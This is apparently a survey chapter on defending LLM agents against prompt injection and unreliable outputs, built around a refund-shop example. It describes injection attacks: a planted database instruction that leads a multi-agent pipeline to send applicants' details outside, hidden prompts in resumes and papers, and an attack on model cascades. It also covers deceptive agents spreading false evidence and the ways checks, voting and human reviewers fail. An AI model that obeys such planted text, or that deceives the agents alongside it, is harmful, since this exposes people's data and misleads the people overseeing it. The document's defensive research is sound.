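CaMeL and FIDES are meant for agents that handle many kinds of task. An organization that needs only a few can use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

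| Pattern | How the refund shop could use it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a message into one of a few fixed actions, such as opening a claim, and never reads the results | It picks the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading the ticket | False data fills in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each claim and returns yes or no, and ordinary code combines the answers | A dishonest message gets a false answer about its own claim |
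| Dual LLM | One model plans with tools and another reads messages without them | The reading model returns something false |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The program handles false values correctly |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes a reply | The query is wrong from the start |

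Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with reasoning and ten case studies, but don't measure attack rates. One case, a furniture retailer's chatbot that files returns and cancels orders, is similar to the refund shop. They suggest having the customer log in and giving the agent access only to that customer's data. This works well for cancellations because customers are already entitled to cancel their orders. But logging in doesn't show that a customer's refund claim is true.

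The case also shows that developers have to decide whose requests to trust. Designs in which the agent plans before reading documents protect against malicious documents but depend on the user being honest. If customers talk to the refund agent directly, the user may be an attacker, and an agent that faithfully plans from the user's request will do what the attacker wants. The shop should therefore have its own code or a clerk start each task, and treat everything the customer writes as data.

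### Errors that pass between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, one of which delegates tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. They set up three CaMeL agents to fetch information about job applicants from a database, summarise it and send the summary to a colleague. When the database contained a planted instruction, the last agent also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent had included the retrieved text in its request to the last agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for, any such system of two or more agents has this weakness if it includes a tool that returns untrusted data.

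The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and data, which carries a record of its origin. This stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 7 percentage points on GPT-5.5 and 1 point on Claude Fable 5, but by 13 to 16 points on the two older models.

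A false statement can spread without containing any instruction. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs with no attacker, an agent that couldn't find data for the machine or dates it had been given returned data for something similar. The agent that requested the data sometimes used it because its program didn't check for substitutions.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports experiments in which each agent held part of the evidence and the group had to work out the facts together. Honest groups could do this, but one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence did serious damage. Honest agents adopted the false evidence, passed it on, and sometimes kept repeating it after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but the group ended up uncertain rather than correct.

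*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such cascades to agents that use each other's outputs as premises, treat repetition as support, and store unchecked claims. Stored claims can also reach agents that never took part in the conversation. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies fabricated claims that move through messages and private memory into articles, which other agents find by searching. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines *false consensus* as a state in which adoption of an error stays above a set threshold for several consecutive rounds, to distinguish lasting failure from brief confusion.

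Repetition does harm because it looks like independent evidence. Suppose half of a group of refund claims are valid, and a report of damage is three times as likely for a valid claim as for an invalid one. After *n* independent reports:

odds that the claim is valid = 1 × 3^*n*

One report makes the claim 75% likely to be valid, and three independent reports make it about 96% likely. If the agents that read the ticket, summarise the case and check the policy all report damage, but all three got it from the customer's message, the correct figure is still 75%. An agent that counts these as three independent reports will pay the claim at an average loss of 25, when a clerk could have settled it for 5. *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from relayed evidence and check whether their sources are independent. For the refund agent, this means passing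 on the origin of each report, so that the agent deciding on the payment can see that all three came from the same message.

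## Experiments on checks between output and action

If the refund agent has a record showing that three reports of damage came from one message, it can weigh them correctly, but it still can't determine whether the goods are damaged. The shop can add a check before it pays a refund. It can leave doubtful claims undecided, pass them to a stronger model, poll several models, compare the agent's answer with other records, or show the answer to a clerk. These checks differ in the resources they require and the errors they stop.

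### Declining to decide

In *selective prediction*, a system decides only the cases whose score clears a threshold and abstains on the rest. Every confidence gate is a form of selective prediction. Chow's rule sets the threshold from the losses that mistakes cause, but an organization that can only guess those losses may prefer to set a limit on errors and find the loosest threshold that meets it. The simplest way is to tune the threshold on labelled cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does this, but claims no formal guarantee for the error rate on new cases.

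*Conformal risk control* adds a guarantee. Suppose the shop has *n* old claims whose validity it has established, and it wants wrong payments to make up at most a share α of all incoming claims. Under the rule that Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, apply to AI agents, the shop would choose the loosest threshold for which:

(invalid claims paid + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

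The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next claim, whose validity nobody knows yet, and treats it as a mistake. With 199 old claims, the shop might find:

| Payment threshold | Claims paid | Invalid claims paid | (Invalid + 1) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 0.85 | 120 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 140 | 14 | 7.5% |

For a limit of 5%, the shop would set the threshold at 0.85. The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the old claims and the next one are equally likely to occur in any order. The next claim is then like a random draw from a pool of 200, so its chance of causing a wrong payment is, on average, no more than 5%. This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated. If they are poor, the shop pays fewer claims automatically.

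The 5% is a share of all claims. Of the 120 claims the shop pays, 9 (7.5%) are invalid. The limit also doesn't minimise the shop's costs. If a wrong payment costs 100 and a clerk costs 5 per claim, the threshold of 0.85 costs the shop 1,295 on these claims, while 0.95 would cost 795.

Even with no errors, the left-hand side of the formula is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled claims. That is a problem for rare cases. Rahman and colleagues wanted to stop untrusted content from changing the arguments of an agent's tool calls, but had at most 22 examples of credentials, such as passwords, in any calibration sample. The lowest limit they could guarantee for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

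Pooling rare cases with common ones gets around the shortage but weakens the protection. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 12% of arguments determined where an action would go, such as the account to pay. If all the errors fall on those arguments, a 1% limit over all arguments permits an error rate of about 8% on them. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the average error was only 2.9%, yet the software allowed every attacked destination argument. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of argument kept the error rate on destinations at or below 0.3%, but the measure of useful work completed fell to between 9.4% and 14.9%, compared with as much as 43% for looser methods. The scores in that comparison also relied on knowing the attacker's text, which a company wouldn't have.

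A company may instead want to limit the error rate among the cases it decides. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows how much abstention this requires at a minimum. Let μ be the error rate if the model decides everything, and *p* the share it decides after abstaining. The errors among decided cases are at most α*p*, and at worst every withheld case is an error, so:

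μ ≤ α*p* + (1 − *p*)

share withheld = 1 − *p* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

On a task of picking out names in text, the largest model Kotte tested had an error rate of 24%, and the smallest had an error rate of 42%. To reduce the error rate among the remaining cases to 10%, a company would have to withhold at least 15.6% of cases with the largest model and at least 35.6% with the smallest. These minimums assume a score that ranks every error below every correct answer. Real scores don't do this, so a company would have to withhold more.

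The weak point is the assumption that the cases used to set a threshold are exchangeable with the new cases. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on a harder one, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Continually adjusting the threshold as results came in did no better. A monitor that received the true outcome of every case correctly certified none of the 16, but a shop that knew every outcome would have little need for the model. Dishonest customers who rewrite their claims to get a favorable score also violate this assumption.

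*CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit the rate of harmful actions among those executed by agents that operate a phone. But each tap determines which screen comes next, so the actions within a run depend on one another, and the labelled cases may contain less information than the same number of independent cases would.

### Escalating to a stronger model

Sending every doubtful claim to a clerk is expensive. In a *model cascade*, a cheap model processes each case first, and a decision step either accepts its answer or passes the case to a stronger model. If the cheap model costs 1 per claim, the strong one costs 20, and the cascade escalates a fifth of the claims, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, a quarter of the cost of using the strong model for everything. FrugalGPT, an early cascade of language models, reportedly cut costs by up to 98.3% with little loss of accuracy.

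These savings depend on the decision step detecting the cheap model's mistakes. If it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the cascade does no better than escalating the same number of claims at random. When it accepts a wrong answer, the claim is never sent to the strong model, even if that model would have answered correctly.

*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit a model cascade by changing only the input text. In a cascade, a decision step either accepts a cheap model's answer or passes the input to a more expensive model. The paper considered attackers who know the internal workings of the cheaper parts and attackers who can only observe the system's answers, delays or costs. Its attack targets the cheap model and the decision step together, because either may compensate if only the other is attacked. Across 33 cascades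 built from 12 models, the attack reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, and raised token cost by up to 148.9% and execution time by up to 108.9%. These are the worst results from many combinations, so they don't show what a typical attack would achieve.

An attacker who wants to run up the shop's bill would force every claim to the strong model, raising the average cost from 5 to 21, slightly more than using the strong model alone. A dishonest customer would instead want the cheap model to approve the claim with high confidence. The shop could reduce that incentive by letting the cheap model settle only small refunds, but it would then escalate more of the honest claims.

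### Asking several models

A vote among models avoids relying on one weak first stage. Suppose three models each judge 10% of claims wrongly and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models each err on 10% of claims and their errors are independent, taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If the models always err on the same claims, the error rate stays at 10%, and a shop using them is paying for three models without reducing its errors.

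Models from different companies share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so, generally, did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

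Shared errors distort grading because a model judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They also simulated 20 employers who each pick a language model at random and interview the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

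For a yes/no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they err on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models wrongly accept invalid claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(both accept an invalid claim) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

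Two models that each accept 10% of invalid claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, and 3.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

A common recommendation is to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models by reading each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its text. With one method of reading it, the average correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false statements and different-family pairs 8.9%. With another method, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. Joint failures also depended on the models' individual error rates, which varied widely from pair to pair. A difference in family is therefore weak evidence of independence, and an organization choosing a second model should measure how often the pair fails together on the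 organization's own claims.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge questions about language that 100 people had also answered. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

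| Questions | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (Kohli, first set) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same, from another source (Kohli) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which explanation fits a story better? (Kohli) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers used the correct answers to identify the best model. A company choosing a model in advance might pick a worse one, and a panel can still beat its average member. Many of Kohli's questions are also ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are interpretations shared by a minority of people.

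Unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. On the first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. If the refund shop escalated only claims on which its models disagree, it would pay any claim that all of them wrongly approved.

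Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models in a pool fail together on a share β of cases, no vote, router or cascade that returns one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. All 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5.2%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. A company therefore can't work out the limit from pairwise correlations and has to count the cases on which every model fails.

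Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that can detect some errors that two models share, without needing labels. The shop could ask each model, separately, whether a parcel arrived before a certain date and whether it arrived on or after that date. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test finds nothing if both models consistently give the wrong date. Gorbett and colleagues report that up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and that the test could show that at least 11% were false.

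Several models are more useful for finding possible problems than for agreeing on an answer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. This is consistent with the results on voting, because an error counts as found if any one system reports it. The drawback is false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. If three checkers each wrongly flag 5% of honest claims, independently of one another, the shop will send about 14% of honest claims to a clerk.

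### Checking against other evidence

More votes can't correct a mistake that all the models make, but a different source of information might. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such a source can matter most when a panel of models is nearly evenly split, since one extra vote decides those cases. It cites a system that calls a logic-checking program only when five models split three to two. This saves computation, but the program never examines cases where all five agree on a wrong answer.

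*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that shows how much the kind of checker matters. GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks into a given pattern, and 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. In one setup, a program that applied the puzzle's rules checked each plan and returned the errors for GPT-4 to fix, after which 88 plans were valid. In the other, GPT-4 checked its own plans, and 55 were valid at the end. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones.

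GPT-4 is an old model, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models plan. The rule-based checker succeeded because the puzzle's rules fully define a valid plan. The refund shop has such rules for only part of its decision, such as the deadline and the price limit. Those rules take almost no effort to check, but the shop needs an observation to establish that a vase arrived broken, such as the courier's delivery record or an inspection of the returned goods.

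Sensors can play this role in industry. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, Wang (2026) had a small model watch simulated data from aircraft engines and call a language model when something looked wrong. The small model calculated an anomaly score, which measures how far the readings depart from normal behaviour. It also estimated its own uncertainty, but that estimate was a much worse guide to when help was needed. Using the anomaly score alone, the system could miss fewer than 5% of critical events while calling the language model on only 6.2% of time steps.

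The language models then wrote 1,600 diagnoses. In the direct comparison of the two models, every answer had the required format. But in 99 of the 1,600 cases, the models rated the severity low or medium although the anomaly score was high. Wang calls 20 of these safety-critical because they might hide a failing part, though the paper describes them in nearly the same terms as the other 79. As a cross-check, Wang proposes that the system escalate automatically when the anomaly score is above 2 and the diagnosis reports low severity.

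Wang didn't test this rule. It would necessarily catch cases like these, because Wang identified them by a disagreement with the anomaly score. It's unclear how often the rule would escalate when the language model was right and the score was wrong. The model and the score also aren't fully independent, because both rely on the same engine sensors and a faulty sensor could make both wrong.

### Certificates that a program can check

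Some checks can come with a mathematical proof. In *Proof-carrying code*, an older idea from computer science, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a proposal from the company Ascendr, applies this idea to the steps around a language model. The model proposes an answer or action in a structured form. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies that the proposal meets stated conditions, and the surrounding software blocks it if no valid proof exists.

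Koomullil gives the example of a medical system that splits a recommendation into claims and looks for evidence about each. A system that reports only how much evidence supports the recommendation might give it 95%, even though the drug's label directly contradicts one claim. The proposed certificate also counts the evidence against each claim, and the software withholds the answer if the contradictions exceed a limit.

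In a trial on a public set of questions, the check caught every contradiction that Koomullil inserted, while wrongly blocking 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. Koomullil revised the trial's hypotheses several times before this run, so a repetition on other data would be more convincing.

A second trial tested certificates for an agent's actions on files. Each action needed a proof that certain conditions held before it and would hold after it. The software blocked none of the harmless actions and 67% of the unsafe ones, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands. Koomullil's target was 95%. The proofs were correct, but the stated conditions didn't rule out the other third of the unsafe actions. A developer could see from the log which conditions were incomplete and extend them.

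These results fit Koomullil's distinction between *computational* and *semantic* verification. A certificate can prove that a calculation followed its specification, given its inputs, but not that the inputs are correct. For the refund shop, Lean could verify that the refund equals the price on the order and that the file contains a courier's report of damage. The proof would still be valid if the courier had photographed the wrong parcel. In the medical example, the certificate depends on language models to split the recommendation into claims and judge whether the evidence supports each one. Koomullil acknowledges that a consistent falsehood supported by corrupted documents would pass.

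The proposal also requires someone to write precise conditions for each decision. Koomullil recommends it only where an error costs about ten times as much as checking for it, as in medicine or regulated finance.

### Human reviewers

A clerk can notice things that nobody wrote a condition for, but may also accept what the screen shows. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

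| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers lost nearly half their accuracy. The system was simulated and had a high error rate, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists using a real product would be misled.

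Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. According to NEJM Clinician, physicians given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct suggestions. Because no group worked without AI, part of that difference may come from correct suggestions helping the second group. Medical training may protect people more than AI training does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two levels of radiology training, but the study was small and used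 written descriptions instead of images.

Model advice can still improve decisions on average. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and switched from right to wrong in 23 cases.

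The sources explain much of both effects. The physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer, and the system was right 92.9% of the time when at least one seemed to, against 65.8% when none did. Relying on the sources was therefore reasonable, but it was risky when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. When a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so some of this gap may exist because the questions with misleading sources were harder. A refund system that quotes the customer's message to justify a payment could mislead a clerk in the same way.

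In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is much lower than those of Dratsch and Chanda, but it isn't comparable with them because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

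An AI agent's work may take reviewers longer to understand than a single answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. The survey also cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. If each review cost 5, that difference would cost a shop 4,800 on 10,000 refund claims.

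These findings matter for law because many rules permit automated decisions only if a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that lawmakers adopted this safeguard without examining whether it works. Green argues that if people can't oversee algorithms as the rules intend, the rules make things worse, because they reduce scrutiny of government algorithms without fixing the algorithms' problems.

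One reply is that oversight fails when organisations design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses what would make two legal safeguards effective: the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. They should also be able to override it without harming their careers, which is difficult if their employer judges them by how many cases they close. They need enough time as well, because a clerk who has 30 seconds per claim has little chance to disagree with the system's score.

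*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports on 280 runs of AI-assisted social science and concludes that human approval makes the results reliable. Three experts assessed the results without knowing which setup had produced each one. When the person in charge refused to approve a flawed study, the researchers counted this as a success, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad work from being published. But a reviewer who refused everything would also score perfectly on that measure, so it has to be read alongside the share of good work that was approved.

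Neither side has much evidence from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Green's criticism seems right about rules that only require a person to be present. The experiments support a narrower rule that requires an organisation to plant known errors among its cases and measure how many its reviewers catch.

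### Adjusting reliance as evidence accumulates

Such measurements would also let the shop decide how much checking it needs. Samani and Atkeson argue that a system should change its reliance on a model as it gathers evidence about the model's reliability, as engineers have long done with noisy sensors. They identify six things the system can adjust: whether the model or another source makes the contribution, how much weight the contribution gets, when the system asks for one, whether it checks the result, how long it keeps using the result, and which options the model may choose from.

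Their block-planning example shows how the decision to check works. Checking 100 plans with GPT-4 prevented 7 invalid plans from running and wrongly rejected one valid plan. If an invalid plan costs *L*, a rejected valid plan costs *R* and a check costs *c*, checking is worthwhile when:

7*L* > 100*c* + *R*

With *L* = 100, *R* = 25 and *c* = 5, the benefit is 700 and the cost is 525, so even this poor checker would be worth using. A checker that caught all 45 invalid plans would be worth far more to the shop.

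Early results are encouraging, but most come from narrow technical tasks. In one study that Samani and Atkeson review, an optimisation program queried a language model sooner when its earlier suggestions had worked and later when they hadn't. The program found solutions up to 67% better than those of a program that relied on the model alone. In another study, on Sudoku, a system learned when a model's assessment of a move needed checking by a stronger verifier. It made fewer checks than a system that checked every move and was nearly as accurate.

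Adapting in this way can hide later failures, because the shop no longer learns whether the outputs it stopped checking were right. Selective labels cause the same problem. Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample of outputs permanently and measuring reliability again after every model update. The sampled outputs need to be compared with an independent reference, since another model may make the same errors.

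Rare, severe errors are harder to manage because they are hard to see in an average. Suppose the shop also lets the agent pay suppliers, and a payment to the wrong account costs 50,000. If the shop checks 3,000 payments and finds no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, since an agent with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000 payments (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the expected loss would be 50 per payment.

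For errors of this kind, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that acts on whatever the model produces, such as the rule-based checker for block plans. The shop's payment system could reject any account that isn't on a list of suppliers confirmed by telephone, however reliable the agent has been. Without such a mechanism, conformal methods can still limit the average risk if new cases resemble the old ones. The robot planner KnowNo does this by having its user choose whenever more than one action passes a calibrated threshold. But the shop would need at least 999 labelled payments to guarantee a limit of 1 in 1,000, and at that limit it could still lose an average of 50 per payment.

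## Measurements of deployed systems

In a laboratory, researchers decide how many inputs carry an attack. The refund shop would also need to know how many of its customers try one, and what happens to the claims that succeed. Only records from deployed systems can provide this information. Most of these records count attempts, which leave text behind, or openings that an attacker could use, because wrong decisions often leave no trace.

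### Hidden text in resumes

The most careful count of attempts comes from hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real resumes for text that software can extract but people can't see on the page. The resumes included 83,277 from a job-matching product, dated July 2024 to November 2025, and 113,405 from several applicant-tracking systems (databases where employers store applications), going back to July 2019.

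Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first uses rules to find text that is tiny, matches the background or leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then classifies each passage as an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident. The second detector gives a model an image of each page along with the extracted text, and asks it to find text that is missing from the image. The second produces fewer false positives but costs 134 times as much per resume, so they used the first for the full count.

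Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 resumes in the newer dataset, and the researchers checked samples of these by hand.

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Scaling up the confirmed cases gives about 724 resumes with hidden text, or 1.2%. The zero in the last row does not rule out missed cases. If 3% of the unflagged resumes contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Hidden text at that rate would add about 1,800 resumes and bring the true share to about 4%. The check also leaves out a quarter of the newer dataset, mainly because the second detector often timed out on very long resumes.

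In the full count, the first detector flagged 2,030 resumes, 1.19% of the newer dataset and 0.91% of the older one. About 14% of its flags were false in the hand check, so the overall share of 1.03% isn't quite the conservative lower bound that Zhang and colleagues call it. Removing that proportion lowers the share to about 0.89%, while any missed cases would raise it, so "about 1%" is a fair summary. Outsiders can't repeat the count because privacy rules and contracts prevent the release of the resumes. One of the researchers works for hireEZ, which uses both detectors in its products.

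More than 90% of the flagged resumes contained no instruction to the model. The hidden text in these listed skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 resumes, or 7 in 10,000, contained an instruction. The researchers found none of the computer-optimised text that achieves some of the highest success rates in laboratory tests.

Filters that look for instructions have trouble detecting hidden text in resumes. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. Two detectors found only 7 and 5 of these. The third found 87, but it flagged so many other resumes that fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text works much better, but the study doesn't count applicants who lie in the visible text.

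"Prompt injection" is also too narrow a term for all of this. In 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models, applicants were already hiding keywords, presumably to get past ordinary keyword searches. The 1% is therefore the share of applicants who try to deceive screening software of any kind.

### A falling share and a rising number

In the older dataset, the share of flagged resumes stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025. Yet Zhang and colleagues estimate that the number of such resumes entering the matching product each month went up. Both can be true, because:

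resumes with hidden text = share with hidden text × resumes received

If the share falls from 1.5% to 1.0%, the number still rises if the company receives more than 1.5 times as many resumes. For example, 1.5% of 100,000 is 1,500, and 1.0% of 200,000 is 2,000. The researchers sampled about 5,000 resumes a month and multiplied each month's rate by the product's known total volume. They couldn't do this for the older dataset because nobody knows how many resumes it was drawn from. An employer needs the share to judge whether to trust a particular resume and the number to decide how many reviewers to hire.

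The paper's summary states that hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. That fits the jump in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the rate in the older dataset had returned to its earlier level. A single month is weak evidence of a rise or fall. At a rate of 1.2%, a sample of 5,000 contains about 60 flagged resumes, and chance alone could easily make that 45 or 75. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the share fell because applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice. Applicants may instead have learned to hide text in ways the detector misses, which would produce the same decline in these data.

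The study can't show whether hidden text ever got anyone an interview, because the records contain no hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems. In Mu and colleagues' laboratory experiment, hidden keywords usually raised the labels of few candidates, but a real system may give keywords more weight. False alarms came mostly from decorative text, watermarks and template leftovers, and no one knows whether they hurt honest applicants' chances. If the hand-checked error rate applies to all 2,030 flagged applicants, about 280 of them had done nothing wrong, and an employer that rejected every flagged resume would have rejected them.

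### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Scientific papers have a similar problem, but there is no comparable count. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a server where scientists post manuscripts. Lin (2025) repeated the search in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* and found 18 such papers, one more than Nikkei Asia. The instructions asked for praise, acceptance or only trivial criticisms, and many papers used identical wording, which suggests the researchers had copied it from each other.

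One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a neutral instruction that didn't benefit the author would work equally well as a trap.

Lin searched the public web for known phrases, a method that misses new wording and any paper whose authors removed the text before posting it, so Lin calls the count of 18 a lower bound, "not an incidence estimate". *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for such text, collected PDFs of 22 preprints and 64 CVs with hidden instructions. That search also relied on known phrases, and the figures have no denominator. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) still cited Lin's count more than a year after the search.

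Conferences could count submissions with hidden text much more completely, since they hold every submission, including those that never become public. A blog post, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, urges two of the largest machine-learning conferences to scan theirs. Even a complete count would measure only attempts, some of which may fail. In Lin's test, hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

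### Reviewers who pass papers to a model

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ICML conference used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke its rules on using language models. The organisers placed an invisible instruction in every submitted PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. They estimated the probability of even one false accusation across the whole conference at 0.0001.

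The conference acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Of these reviewers, 506 had submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases, and a person checked every case. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

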